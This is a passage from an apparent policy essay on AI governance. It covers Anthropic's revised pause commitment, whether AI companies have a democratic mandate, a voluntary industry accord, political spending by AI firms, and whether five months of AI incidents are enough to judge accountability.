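Anthropic suspended some of its work six months later, so Transformer's headline about the policy change, "The end of voluntary pauses", turned out to be too strong. But the new policy removes the old promise in a close race, when a company is under the greatest pressure to take risks and the promise would have been most useful. Anthropic needed no permission from a court or regulator to make the change. Customers and employees could leave in protest, but they had no right to hold the company to its earlier promise.

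### Whether anyone gave the companies a mandate

In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that nobody had voted for the changes AI would bring, and asked who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was uncomfortable with a few companies making decisions about those changes, and that this was one reason he favoured regulation.

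In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the industry needed to control its pace. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". He said that if experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies might already face.

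President Trump at first rejected new guardrails, saying the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. He was at least claiming an electoral mandate, though he can't run again. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies promised to police themselves, with outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it gives the public no enforceable right to an explanation.

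Amodei's proposals would give outsiders more influence over how quickly companies build advanced AI and what precautions they take. One objection is that nobody asked the public whether to build it at all. The nonprofits make a similar point in their complaint, where they criticize companies for treating the development of dangerous products "as inevitable". Outside evaluators can find flaws in a system, but their findings don't settle whether people wanted it in the first place.

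The companies have legal permission for their work because elected governments could forbid it and have not. The companies could cite this as a mandate, but it is a weak one. A legislature may stay silent because its members disagree or don't understand the technology, and an American legislature doesn't represent most of the people at risk. Australia and more than 20 other countries have called for AI to remain under human control, but the United States and China have not joined them.

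Americans voted in November, and Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the winning Democrats stress the need to regulate AI. But people were also voting on many other issues, and the AI industry had tried to influence their choice. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a rival group that opposes separate state laws. It is awkward for a company to want voters to judge it while it pays to influence the result.

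### What five months can show

Penalties for large companies usually take longer than this. In September 2017 Equifax, an American credit agency, announced that hackers had stolen the personal data of more than 140 million people. Its chief executive left within three weeks, but the company didn't reach its main settlement with federal and state authorities until July 2019. On that timetable, it would be surprising if a court had already punished OpenAI. The lack of dismissals at the top is slightly more informative, since boards can act quickly, but the AI incidents also did far less harm. A board might reasonably dismiss a chief executive over a breach that exposed 140 million people but not over an intrusion that exposed five datasets.

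These incidents are also a poor sample. The sample includes only incidents that a victim noticed or a company chose to report, and most of the detailed evidence concerns one company. It can't show whether forums would respond more firmly to a disaster, or whether fear of the pending lawsuits will make developers more careful over the next few years.

Robinson, the former OpenAI employee, points out that people made aviation and nuclear engineering safe by learning from hundreds of incidents, some of which killed many people. The Australian government is taking a similar approach by writing a law in response to a breach that its existing laws didn't cover. This approach works if people are still able to write laws after the first serious failure.
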